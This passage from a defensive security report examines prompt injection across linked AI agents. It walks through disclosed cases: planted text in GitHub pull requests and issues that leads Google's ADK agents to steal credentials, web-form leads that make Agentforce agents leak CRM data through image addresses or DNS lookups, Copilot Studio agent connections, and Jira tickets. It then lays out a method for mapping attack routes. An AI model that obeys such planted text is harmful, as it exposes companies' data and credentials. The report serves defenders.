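Narisetty and colleagues place prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. They conclude from the history of these attacks that "detection lost and structure won". Developers had more success against SQL injection by fixing the structure of queries in advance than by trying to recognize hostile ones. If no one can build that structure into the model, developers have to put it outside the model, in ordinary code that controls which actions may run.

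Sources disagree about which older flaw is the best guide. David C counts buffer overflows, in which attacker data overwrites a program's memory and may run as code, among the flaws that can be properly fixed, for example by processors that tag memory by purpose. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* treats the same flaw as the closest parallel to prompt injection and notes that containing it took about three decades of layered defenses, because no single one was enough. The second view is probably more useful for planning, since it leads a company to expect several partial defenses and years of work.

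David C's objection applies only to the part of the comparison that concerns the interpreter, where a database and a model do differ. The other part is the path the text takes, from an outsider's form into a trusted record and then to a system that acts on it with someone else's authority. That path is the same in all three attacks, so lessons about it still apply to agents.

### Attacks that combine the old and the new

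An attacker can also use a model to deliver one of the older attacks. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) surveys these combinations and finds that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a database, browser or internal server that trusts its output, rather than creating the underlying flaw.

The researcher Johann Rehberger gave the model on DeepSeek's chat site a script in encoded form and asked it to decode the text. The chat page displayed the answer without escaping it for HTML, so the browser ran the script, which could read the user's login token. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian note that the same flaw would become stored cross-site scripting if an application saved the model's answer in a ticket or report and showed it to someone else, though they didn't test this.

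They did test a combination with server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an internal address that outsiders can't reach. Their test application answers questions about concerts. In one scenario, an attacker posts a review of an event, and the assistant reads it when another user asks about that event. The review claims that a policy update has added an internal administrative address to the list of permitted ones. Across the five scenarios, seven models varied considerably in how often they complied. The application's code did not restrict which addresses the assistant could fetch, so the tests measure the models' behavior and not how common the flaw is. The hardened version kept its list of permitted addresses in the prompt, where a review could contradict it, instead of enforcing the list in code, which a review could not have overridden.

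McHugh reports a case closer to agents recruiting agents, from an authorized test of a system that managed customer accounts. The tester asked one agent to transfer the conversation to an account-management agent, along with what looked like an internal task. They described the request as an approved diagnostic and put an SQL injection in the customer number. The tester attacked directly through the chat, with nothing stored, and McHugh doesn't name the system or report how often the attack worked. Still, the case shows that text can pass through one agent and work as an SQL attack in another agent's tool.

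The broader claims have less evidence. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) argues that combined attacks get past web firewalls and even parameterized queries, but it mostly reviews other people's cases and acknowledges that few studies measure success rates in the wild. Its claim about parameterized queries is right only when the model writes the whole query, because the developer then has no fixed structure to protect. If the model only fills in a value, such as a customer number, parameterized queries work as well as before, and they would have stopped the SQL part of McHugh's attack.

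An agent's tools should therefore treat whatever the model sends them as untrusted input. Unsafe handling of that input is the only weakness in a combined attack that has a complete fix, so there is little excuse for leaving it in place.

### What carries over, and what doesn't

**Distrust of stored data** applies fully to agents. Ollmann wrote that each application that retrieves stored data must apply its own checks, whatever an earlier application did. A ticket written by an outsider is still untrusted after a year in the company's database. If one agent summarizes that ticket and another reads the summary, the summary deserves no more trust than the ticket.

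**Tracing data from source to use** also carries over, but it is harder. Dahse and Holz could match reads with writes because the code determined where each value went. With agent discovery, no line of code connects a ticket's description to a record-editing agent. A defender has to assume that text read by an agent can reach every tool available to that agent or to any agent it can call. Ollmann's suggestion that testers put a unique identifier in each test submission still helps, because they can trace an effect seen weeks later back to the field where it entered.

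*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) also treats prompt injection from databases as a data-flow problem and gives an informal rule that unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt. That rule suits an agent that needs only numbers or fixed categories. A help-desk agent has to read what the customer wrote, so the limits have to be on what it can do afterwards. One way to do this is to keep outside text from influencing which actions the agent chooses.

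**Limiting the interpreter's authority** also applies to agents, though it was only a partial defense against SQL injection. Anley advised giving an application's database account only the permissions it needs. The sample application in the same paper logs in as the server's built-in administrator, so an attacker who injected a command could have taken over the whole database. A narrower account would have prevented that but not the password attack, because the site has to be able to change passwords. Similarly, a record-editing agent with few permissions can still make a harmful edit to a record it is supposed to edit.

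Escaping does not carry over to prompt injection. The nearest substitute is to accept only values in a strict format, which Anley preferred to altering bad input. A field that can hold only a date or a six-digit order number cannot contain a request. Strict formats can protect some of the data agents pass to each other, but not the free-text description that makes a ticket useful.

**Prompt injection can't be fixed completely at one point.** A web developer can find the vulnerable query, parameterize it and consider that flaw closed. Someone who secures agents has to combine measures that each leave some risk. David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

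## Comparable cases in software development, CRM and ticketing

AppOmni's demonstration concerned one product, but between June 2025 and September 2026 other researchers published similarly structured attacks on a Google code repository, Salesforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio and Atlassian's Jira. Only in the Google case did a stranger's text clearly lead one agent to start a more powerful one. In the Salesforce and Jira cases, the agent that read the text already had the access the attacker wanted. In the Copilot Studio case, the attacker didn't need to plant any text.

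A defense that blocks one of these attacks may do nothing against another, so it helps to compare each case with the four conditions given earlier: a field the attacker can write to, an agent that reads it, a route to a more capable agent, and an action that runs without an effective check.

### Google's ADK repository

Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building AI agents, in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can report a problem there by opening an issue, or propose a code change by opening a pull request. Google used agents to help sort these contributions. In *I'll Just Call You* (2026), Dan Lisichkin of the security company Pillar Security describes two ways an outsider could have used a public agent to start one reserved for Google's maintainers.

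The public agent triaged pull requests. Its three tools let it fetch a pull request's details, add a label and post a comment. The reserved agents ran on Gemini, Google's language model, and carried out requests from trusted people. To start one, a maintainer posted a comment that began with a set keyword. A script checked that the commenter had a trusted role in the repository, then passed the rest of the comment to the agent as its prompt.

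The weak point was adk-bot, the account the triage agent used to post comments. It was an ordinary user account, not one of GitHub's special accounts for automation, and Google had made it a collaborator, a role that passed the check. An outsider who could get the triage agent to post a comment with the right opening could therefore start a reserved agent and write its prompt.

#### The first path

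The attack that Lisichkin reported to Google on June 2, 2026, has four steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request with planted text in its description.
2. The triage agent reads the description and posts a comment, as adk-bot, that begins with the keyword.
3. The script finds that a collaborator wrote the comment and starts the reserved agent.
4. The reserved agent follows the attacker's request. Its configuration didn't restrict shell commands, so it could read the GitHub access token stored on the machine where it ran.

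Lisichkin tested this in Pillar's lab on a replica of Google's setup. The model ignored the first attempts because its instructions told it to check pull requests against the project's contribution guidelines. The attack worked once Lisichkin made the pull request look as if it followed those guidelines and described the handover as a routine part of triage. Lisichkin doesn't report how often the final version worked.

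Some evidence also comes from the live repository, where another researcher had already got the real triage agent to print a test phrase in a comment. In the abstract for a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Lisichkin writes that the impact looked "almost boring" at first, since an attacker could only make an agent post a comment. The comment became dangerous because another program acted on it.

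The stolen token could change issues and pull requests but not code. Its holder could edit other people's comments, approve changes and dismiss reviews. In an attack Lisichkin outlined, the attacker first earns trust with genuine contributions, then submits a pull request that hides malicious code alongside a real fix. When a member of the project asks for a review, the attacker opens a second pull request containing the planted text. The hijacked agent then rewrites the member's comment on the first pull request to look like a request for an automated review, adds a fake approval and changes the labels. To a maintainer, the change would look reviewed and ready to merge.

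#### The second path

Within days of Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added two more automated jobs to the repository. One ran an agent that analyzed issues from outside users and could comment on them as adk-bot. The other started when a trusted person posted a particular command, and ran an agent that wrote a fix for the issue. Planted text in an issue could get the first agent to post the command that started the second.

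Google had limited the code-writing agent to commands that began with one of two approved programs and contained no special characters. The limit failed because one of those programs can launch others, and because the check didn't cover the agent's file-writing tools. The approved programs also ran with adk-bot's credentials, so an attacker could do some damage without bypassing the limit.

According to Lisichkin, someone who only opened an issue could have run commands on the machine and copied the credentials stored there. These were adk-bot's long-lived access token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud service account. A video that Lisichkin sent to Google shows text planted in an issue leading to the theft of an access token.

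The attacker may not have needed the second agent for this. The same script ran both jobs, and the analysis job also had adk-bot's token and Google Cloud credentials in its environment. If the first agent could run the same commands, the attack would have been a plain indirect injection.

#### What the credentials could do

The damage from the second path depends on what the stolen credentials allowed. The job's configuration granted permission to write code to the repository, but only to a temporary token that the job didn't use. The permissions of adk-bot's own token weren't public. Lisichkin says they may have been narrow, and that nobody outside Google could tell whether an attacker could have pushed code directly to the main branch. However, the July 2 entry in Lisichkin's timeline calls the token "broadly scoped" without giving evidence.

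Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. It also said the impact was reduced because code must pass through an internal import and review step before it reaches the codebase. Someone with the stolen key could still have run up costs or exposed whatever that project held, but a poisoned release of ADK was less likely than the list of stolen credentials suggests.

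#### Google's fix and the refused reward

Google accepted the first report within a day and hardened the repository. On July 9 its reward panel declined to pay for the report, though it gave Lisichkin an honorable mention. The panel reasoned that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious change, and that it doesn't reward software supply chain attacks that depend on tricking a person.

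Google had removed the jobs in the second report by July 2 and confirmed the fix on July 21. The panel hadn't decided on a reward for that report when Lisichkin published on August 3.

The panel was right that the first attack could not harm ADK's users without a person's approval. Lisichkin agrees that human review and similar safeguards kept the repository from being compromised. But the attack forged the evidence that this person would rely on, so the merge step was a weaker check than it appears. The panel's reasoning also doesn't apply to the second path, where an attacker could steal credentials without deceiving anyone.

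#### How closely it matches

The first path meets all four conditions. Anyone with a GitHub account could write the text, and the triage agent read it. The route was a comment, a shared record that a second agent picks up. The check on the commenter's role ran correctly but tested the wrong thing, because it established who posted the comment and not whose text had led to it. This is mainly an access gap, because the attacker got past a barrier meant to admit only trusted people, although the reserved agent also had tools that the triage agent lacked.

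Google's agents were connected without a discovery feature. Neither job was designed to call the other, so a list of the connections developers had deliberately built between agents would not have included this one. Lisichkin argues that each part of the system was defensible on its own.

#### Pillar's claim to the first production case

Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system, which is true only in a narrow sense. AppOmni had published the attack on Now Assist nine months earlier, but Costello had set up the agents and tickets for that test. In the ADK case, Google had set up the agents, accounts and trigger for its own use, and Lisichkin found an existing route. The ADK case is therefore stronger evidence than the Now Assist test that such routes arise without a researcher's help.

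Still, Lisichkin ran the first attack on a replica and does not describe running either full chain against Google's repository. It is more accurate to call this an early, possibly the first, published case of this kind of vulnerability in a live system. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* notes that nobody has confirmed an attack on the production system.

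### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track customers and possible sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission as a sales lead. Agents built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, can read those leads and look up other customer records. Anyone who can fill in the form can therefore submit text that an agent with access to customer records may read.

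#### ForcedLeak

On July 28, 2025, Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, its name for an attack on this arrangement. The attack affected any organization that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on and scored 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The planted text stayed in a lead until an employee asked the agent about that lead. The agent then followed the instructions in the text and put CRM data into the web address of an image. When a browser loads an image, it sends the full address to the server hosting the image, so the data ends up in that server's logs.

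Salesforce blocked images from untrusted sites, but its list of trusted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Noma's researchers registered the domain and received lead data in their logs.

Salesforce corrected the list. It also secured the expired domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. On September 8, it began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce (The Register, 2025). According to Martin's *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (2025), the patches prevent agents from sending their output to untrusted addresses.

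#### SalesBleed

A year later, Zenity Labs got around that protection. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack, SalesBleed, which Zenity published on September 24, 2026. SalesBleed also began with a Web-to-Lead form. When an Agentforce agent processed the lead during normal work, it read planted instructions to look up company names, deal sizes and other account data and send them out.

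This time the data left through DNS, the system computers use to find the server behind a domain name. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for it. If the agent's output contains a link with stolen data in the domain name, looking up that name sends the data to the attacker's server, even if nobody clicks the link. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on August 18.

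#### Was a second agent involved?

The ForcedLeak and SalesBleed attacks probably did not depend on one agent passing instructions to another. Press accounts of ForcedLeak describe a single agent that both read the lead and retrieved the data. For SalesBleed, Poireault quotes Zenity as saying the injection could have requested anything that "the subagent's Query Records tool" can reach. The word "subagent" suggests that Agentforce divided the work internally, but Poireault describes the planted text as hijacking the agent that processes the lead, with no handover to a more privileged one.

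On this evidence, both attacks are stored injections against a single agent. They meet the first, second and fourth conditions. The third does not apply because the agent that read the injected text already had access to the customer records.

Moving the query tool to a separate agent would help only if the company also controlled which agents could call the new one. Otherwise an attacker could use the planted text to get the agent that reads leads to call it, as in the ticket attack on Now Assist.

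#### Repeated attacks through public forms

ForcedLeak and SalesBleed are part of a longer series of attacks. In August 2025, Zenity presented an attack on Einstein, the older Salesforce assistant, that used public customer support forms. The planted text had no effect until an employee's question brought it into the assistant's prompt, where it could make the assistant corrupt or alter records. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed that public forms could be used to make both Agentforce and Copilot Studio leak company data, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Salesforce and Microsoft both released patches.

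The four disclosures came within little more than a year, and all involved text submitted from outside. Salesforce's fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed blocked particular routes for sending data out. They were worth making, but agents with access to customer records still read text written by strangers. Filtering outgoing links also does nothing against the Einstein attack, which did its damage inside the company's own records.

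### Copilot Studio's Connected Agents

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building agents with little or no programming. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Connected Agents, which lets one agent use another agent's tools and knowledge. For example, someone who has set up one agent to send email can let other agents send email through it.

Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* describes an attack on a company's support agent that sends email from the official support address. The agent's email tool runs with the maker's credentials so that messages come from the support mailbox. The attacker, who could be a guest user or a departing employee, gains access to the same environment, Microsoft's term for a workspace that holds a group of agents. They then build their own agent, connect it to the support agent, and make the support agent send whatever they like. Zenity Labs demonstrated the attack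 in a proof of concept that sent emails under the company's name.

The attacker writes the calling agent's instructions openly, so this is not a prompt injection and the first two conditions are absent. The third and fourth are present, since one agent can reach another's tool and nothing checks who requested the email before it goes out. The attack also requires much more access than submitting a web form, because the attacker must be able to build agents inside the company's environment.

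An attacker could also exploit this connection with planted text. If a maker connects a public-facing agent to the support agent for a legitimate reason, a stranger who can influence the public agent may be able to send email from the official address. Zenity Labs warns of this risk but demonstrates only an attack that uses the attacker's own agent.

#### The current default

Zenity Labs found that Copilot Studio let other agents connect to every new agent by default, and this was still the case as of April 2026. Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent* states that any agent can connect to another in the same environment by default. To prevent this, a maker has to turn off "Let other agents connect to and use this one" in the agent's settings.

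The default limits who can connect. According to the same documentation, the target agent must be published, and the person making the connection must own it or have it shared with them. Zenity Labs also mentions editing rights as the way a colleague could connect, although elsewhere it says that all agents in the environment can do so. It advises assuming that anyone on the internet can anonymously reach an agent with this feature enabled, which is a cautious rule for planning but doesn't describe the default.

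An auditor should therefore check how widely each agent is shared as well as the switch. The auditor could also check whether a connection passes on the conversation history. It does so unless the maker clears a box, so the second agent may receive outside text unrelated to its task.

#### Microsoft's position

Zenity Labs says that connecting to a colleague's agent in this way is possible "by design", but that phrase didn't come from Microsoft. Underhill's (2025) report on the research, *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*, doesn't include a comment from Microsoft either.

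Microsoft's closest thing to a public position is a February 2026 post listing ten common mistakes in setting up agents (Microsoft, 2026). The list does not include Connected Agents, but it does include two of the conditions that make the attack worse: sharing an agent too widely and letting its tools use the maker's credentials. Microsoft presents both as configuration choices that customers can correct.

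Sources disagree about whose credentials Copilot Studio tools use by default. A Microsoft post says that tools use the credentials of the person chatting with the agent unless a maker changes this, but it also says that maker credentials are the default for "certain tools". In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio defaults to the creator's credentials. An auditor can't settle this from the documentation and should check each tool.

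On August 25, 2026, Microsoft was due to start letting administrators block maker credentials for all tools in an environment, according to a copy of its notice published by itelio. The block is off by default. A company whose support agent has to send from a shared mailbox may need to find another way to send the mail before it can use the block in that agent's environment.

### Jira Service Management

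The ticketing case is the simplest. Companies use Atlassian's Jira Service Management to handle requests from customers and staff. In 2025 Atlassian released a server that connects AI tools to its products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to data and tools.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), published by the network security company Cato Networks, demonstrates an attack that begins when an outsider submits a support ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then uses an AI tool to process the ticket. The tool acts with the engineer's permissions, so it can read internal data that the outsider can't. It follows the planted instructions and writes that data into the ticket, where the outsider reads it.

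As in Costello's attack, the stolen data leaves through a ticket that the attacker is allowed to open. Unlike in that attack, the engineer's AI tool could both read and write, so the attack did not require another agent. The case meets the first, second and fourth conditions, and the third does not apply.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack, which they present as a scenario rather than something they tested. A ticket from a compromised partner account makes the AI tool add a malicious link to every open issue, and an employee later clicks the link and downloads malware.

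They don't report a fix or a response from Atlassian, and they say the problem isn't specific to one vendor. In an undated note to customers, Atlassian acknowledges that attackers can hide commands in data that a model reads. It recommends giving AI tools minimal access and requiring a person's approval before any action that changes data. A person approving the ticket update could have noticed the internal data in it.

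### How the cases compare

The four middle columns of this table correspond to the four conditions.

| Case | Field the attacker could write | Agent that read it | Route to a stronger agent | What ran without an effective check | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ADK, first path** | Pull request description | Triage agent | A comment from a collaborator's account | Theft of a token that could edit comments and approve changes | Hardened the repository, refused a reward |
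| **ADK, second path** | Issue text | Issue-analysis agent | The same, but perhaps not needed | Commands that could copy stored credentials | Removed the jobs; reward undecided at publication |
| **ForcedLeak** | Web-to-Lead form | Agentforce agent | None described | Sending lead data out in an image address | Secured the domain, enforced trusted addresses |
| **SalesBleed** | Web-to-Lead form | Agentforce agent | None described | Looking up account data and sending it out through DNS | Fixed the bypass |
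| **Connected Agents** | None needed | None | A connection setting that is on by default | Email from the company's official address | No reply reported; still on by default in April 2026 |
| **Jira Service Management** | Support ticket | Engineer's AI tool | None needed | Copying internal data into the attacker's ticket | General advice to customers |

A company could remove every route between its agents and still be open to the Salesforce and Jira attacks.

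### Whether anyone has used these attacks for real

As of early December 2026, no public source reliably confirms that a real attacker has used any of these techniques against a company. Some reports suggest that this has happened, but their evidence doesn't support the claim.

Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* says hackers are exploiting Connected Agents and cites Zenity Labs. But Zenity Labs' own post describes only a demonstration by its researchers, and Underhill also calls it a proof of concept. The OECD entry on Capsule Security's findings says the vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice", but its AI-generated summary describes only a discovery by security researchers.

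The ADK case comes closest to evidence of outside interest. Lisichkin gave Google a log of injection attempts by other people across the repository. At least one of those people was another researcher, and nothing published shows that any of them reached a reserved agent. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused the ForcedLeak flaw.

The lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened, because the actions run under legitimate accounts and, with Connected Agents, the invoked agent's activity page showed no record of the call. A company budgeting for defenses should treat these attacks as proven to work in tests, with an unknown rate of real use.

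### Who is responsible

Vendors disagree about whether such behavior is a flaw in their products. Salesforce treated ForcedLeak and SalesBleed as flaws and fixed them. ServiceNow said its agents had behaved as intended. Atlassian calls the use of AI tools with its products "a customer-elected action", and Microsoft describes risky agent settings as misconfigurations.

Vendors seem more willing to issue a fix when an attack bypasses a control they had promised. ForcedLeak and SalesBleed both bypassed a Salesforce safeguard against sending data to untrusted addresses. In the Now Assist and Jira attacks, the permission checks worked as designed, so there was no broken control to repair. This distinction is not fixed, however. Microsoft rated one injection against a Copilot Studio agent critical and fixed it within two months, according to *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025).

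The vendors' best argument is that only the customer knows which agents should work together and what data each needs. Microsoft also gives customers warnings and administrative controls. Its *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, from November 2026, assigns governance to the customer's administrators, with separate leads for environments, identities and data protection.

Researchers reply that the default setting applies when nobody makes a choice. Zenity Labs advises makers to turn off Connected Agents before publishing an agent, which implies that Microsoft chose the wrong default. Underhill writes that the feature implicitly treats all agents in an environment as equally trustworthy. Maxwell-Stewart adds that agents gain their access "quietly", through their tools, knowledge and identity, with no single obvious step where someone grants it.

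Microsoft's own posts lend some support to this view. Its February post says that small, well-intentioned choices repeatedly create security gaps in real companies. In the post's example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to an internal database and turns off authentication, without any alert or review. Microsoft concedes in a separate post that a system can be "working as designed" and still do things a person would be unlikely to approve.

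Like AppOmni, the companies behind this research sell related products. Zenity Labs, for instance, recommends Zenity's own inventory tool for seeing which agents are connected. But the argument about defaults relies on settings that Microsoft itself documents.

The researchers have the stronger case on defaults. Microsoft could leave connections off by default and have makers choose which agents may call theirs, which would take only a few extra clicks. General assurances like Atlassian's are not enough. Willison quotes Atlassian as saying that its MCP server keeps data secure and within permissions, but in the Jira attack the outsider got the data even though the AI tool stayed within the engineer's permissions.

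But safer defaults would not have prevented every case. Google was both the vendor and the customer in the ADK repository. It chose the accounts, wrote the triggers and knew the toolkit as well as anyone, but it still gave a public agent an account that could start a private agent.

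## Finding the paths from outside text to privileged tools

Google's ADK repository contained an unplanned route between two agents, and Lisichkin concludes that threat models built around individual components miss such routes. A defender therefore has to examine the connections as well as the agents, by listing the parts of the deployment, drawing them as a graph, and searching it for routes that start with text an outsider can write and end at a tool that can do harm.

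Security teams already trace such paths for employee accounts. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) describes attack graphs of Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Tools such as BloodHound map the directory's accounts, computers and groups, and show routes from an ordinary account to one that controls the whole network. BloodHound can get much of this information from the directory itself, but the connections between agents are spread across team settings, trigger rules and shared records, so someone has to collect them, partly by hand.

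### Four lists

1. **Every field that outsiders or low-privileged users can write.** Besides tickets, web forms and emails, include comments, attachments and file names. Text that employees write about themselves, such as a staff profile, also counts. Note who can write each field.
2. **Every agent that reads each field.** Check the agent's tools, not its description, because an agent with a general lookup tool can read every field in a table.
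3. **Every agent that those agents can reach.** Include agent discovery, fixed handovers and tasks assigned by an orchestrator. Then add the agents that the newly listed ones can reach, and continue until no new names appear.
4. **Every tool that changes records, grants access or sends data.** Note which account each tool runs under and whether it waits for approval.

Tools that read private data are worth marking too, since an attacker needs one to steal data. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) sorts tools into those that take in outside text, those that read private data and those that send data out. Of 1,360 MCP servers, 370 had at least one of these kinds of tool, but only two had all three. A reviewer who checked each server separately would therefore find almost none that could support a complete theft, but an agent connected to several servers could combine their tools.

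On ServiceNow, the inventory can start from the "Create and manage" page of AI Agent Studio, which lists both agents and workflows. The AI Agent Index notes that each agent has one setting for who may discover or invoke it and another for what data it can access. Both settings belong in the inventory, because an agent that few people can invoke may still be able to access a lot of data.

### Drawing the graph

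Each field, agent and tool is a point on the graph, and the arrows show where text or a request can travel. An arrow runs from a field to each agent that reads it, and from an agent to each of its tools and each agent it can call. Calls between agents need a second arrow for the reply, because if a powerful agent requests a summary from an agent that reads tickets, the reply can contain planted text.

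Lisichkin advises treating any agent that reads untrusted text as potentially under an attacker's control. This means keeping an arrow in the graph even if the model usually refuses suspicious requests. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, labels each arrow in a similar graph with the attacker's technique and any condition the step depends on, and marks the arrows that a defense could cut.

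*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) builds its graph while the agents run. In its example, a user asks an agent to read a new text message, and the message contains an instruction to have a settings agent uninstall an app. The graph then contains the user, the message agent and the settings agent. This helps decide whether to allow a call in progress, but an inventory has to show calls that agents have not made yet. It also has to start from the message, because its sender is the attacker.

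Larkfield Pumps, a company invented for illustration, sells and services industrial pumps. It has ten agents on one chat channel, and each can call any other.

| Agent | Outside text it reads | Consequential tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket Sorter | Ticket description, from customers with a login | None |
| Lead Scorer | Web-form comment, from anyone | None |
| Inbox Assistant | Email body, from anyone | None |
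| Supplier Checker | Profile notes, from suppliers with a login | None |
| Record Editor | None | `update_record` |
| Access Agent | None | `grant_role` |
| Mail Agent | None | `send_email` |
| Refund Agent | None | `issue_refund` |
| Policy Finder | None, since only HR writes the policies | None |
| Stock Checker | None, since stock counts are numbers | None |

In the graph, the ticket description leads to the Ticket Sorter, which can call the other nine agents, so a customer's text can reach all four dangerous tools. The same is true of the other three fields, which makes 16 combinations of field and tool. A reviewer who checked one row at a time would miss these paths and approve all ten agents, because no agent both reads outside text and has a dangerous tool.

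The Record Editor in this example accepts a record number and a new value, but can't open records itself. Many real record editors can, so they would belong in both columns, and an attacker wouldn't need a second agent.

### The arithmetic of reach

If every agent in a group of *n* can call every other, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) possible calls. Ten agents have 10 × 9 = 90. Two separate teams of five have 2 × 5 × 4 = 40, and five separate pairs have 5 × 2 × 1 = 10.

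Smaller groups help, but which agents share a group matters more. Larkfield has four agents that read outside text and four with consequential tools. The last column counts the possible calls from one of those readers to an agent with consequential tools.

| Grouping | Possible calls | Calls from a reader to a powerful agent |
|---|---|---|
| One team of ten | 90 | 16 |
| Two teams of five | 40 | 0 to 8 |
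| Five pairs | 10 | 0 to 4 |

Two teams of five have no dangerous calls if all the readers are in one team and all the powerful agents are in the other. Five pairs have four dangerous calls if each reader is paired with a powerful agent. The pairs can therefore be more dangerous, even though they have only a quarter as many calls.

A request can also travel further than the number of possible calls suggests. If Larkfield arranged its agents in a ring, with each able to call only the next, there would be ten possible calls, the same as with five pairs. But a request could pass around the ring to any agent, so all 16 combinations would remain. Likewise, if the Policy Finder belonged to both teams of five, it could pass requests between them and undo the separation, even though it has no dangerous tool and reads no outside text.

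Listing every route by hand is impractical. In the single team of ten, a request can get from the Ticket Sorter to the Access Agent in 109,601 ways without passing through any agent twice. A defender only needs to know whether a route exists, and finding the shortest one is enough to show that. A short script can do this by starting at a field, marking the agents its text can reach directly, then the agents those can reach, and so on until it finds no more. The script should run again after each fix, because blocking the direct call from the Ticket Sorter to the Access Agent, for instance, achieves little if the Stock Checker can still pass on the request.

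### Ranking the routes

Even 16 routes are too many to fix at once. A simple way to prioritize them is to score each from 0 to 2 on four questions.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the text? | A few trusted staff | Anyone with a login | Anyone at all |
| Whose permissions apply? | An employee with narrow access | An employee with broad access | An administrator or a powerful service account |
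| Can the company undo the action? | Fully | Partly, or at a cost | No |
| Does a person approve it? | Every time | Sometimes | Never |

At Larkfield, IT administrators use the Ticket Sorter, and an order clerk who can edit only delivery notes uses the Inbox Assistant. The Record Editor and the Access Agent run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation. The Mail Agent and the Refund Agent each use a powerful service account. A person approves every new role and any refund above £500. Five of the routes then score as follows:

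| Route | Writer | Permissions | Undo | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-form comment → Lead Scorer → Mail Agent → `send_email` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **8** |
| Ticket description → Ticket Sorter → Record Editor → `update_record` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **7** |
| Email body → Inbox Assistant → Refund Agent → `issue_refund` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **6** |
| Ticket description → Ticket Sorter → Access Agent → `grant_role` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | **5** |
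| Email body → Inbox Assistant → Record Editor → `update_record` | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **4** |

`update_record` appears both near the top and at the bottom. A customer can read their own ticket, so if the Record Editor copies private text into it, restoring the old description doesn't undo what the customer has already seen. A stranger who sends an email has no login and can't read the altered delivery note, which the clerk can restore.

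The role assignment could do the most damage, but it scores only 5 because a person approves it. If that person approves requests out of habit, the true score is closer to 7. Approval also gives no protection if the attacker can supply it. In BodySnatcher, the tool that created the records was in supervised mode, but Costello was impersonating the administrator and could also send the approval.

The totals help decide which routes to fix first, but they don't estimate how likely an attack is. A company that can't tolerate a particular outcome, such as a stranger becoming an administrator, should fix every route to it, whatever the total. It also helps to look for arrows that many routes share. For example, moving the Mail Agent to its own channel would remove four of the 16 combinations.

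### Routes that an inventory misses

An inventory based on chat channels misses agents that start without a conversation. ServiceNow supplies a Work allocator agent that automatically fetches tickets from the backlog and assigns them to staff. ServiceNow's *Activate AI Agents for Service Mapping* describes two agents that are off by default but, once activated, run in the background without further input. Other agents start when a comment or record appears, as the maintainers' agents did in the ADK repository. These triggers also help attackers, who no longer have to wait for an employee to open the right ticket. A defender should search for scheduled jobs, record rules, incoming-mail rules and repository workflows that start an agent, and draw an arrow from each triggering record to the agent it starts.

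Shared accounts hide routes because a company's tools may not use the permissions it set for each person. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) examined a production database of about 42 million nodes that agents query to learn about a company's code. The agents' tools connected through one shared session that didn't enforce per-user permissions, so anyone with an authenticated session could change what other people's agents would later read. A list of users and their roles would not show this. The inventory should instead record the credential behind each tool and every agent and person who can use it.

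The inventory should include every active agent, even those with no channel, which are also easy to overlook. Costello found that ServiceNow could still run them. The inventory should also cover callers outside the platform, because ServiceNow can offer its agents and record operations as MCP tools to external agents that won't appear in its own list of agents.

The hardest routes to see run through records that one agent writes and another reads. Suppose Larkfield's Lead Scorer saves a short note on each lead, and the Mail Agent reads those notes overnight to draft follow-up emails. A stranger's request can pass from the web form into the note and on to the Mail Agent, although neither agent calls the other. Putting the agents in separate teams would not break this route. The graph shows the route only if it also has an arrow from each writing tool to the fields that tool fills, including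 tools that seem harmless, such as one that saves a summary.

Execution logs offer a partial check on the graph. If a log shows a call that the graph lacks, an arrow is missing. A route can exist without appearing in the logs if nobody has used it yet.

### Using OWASP's list

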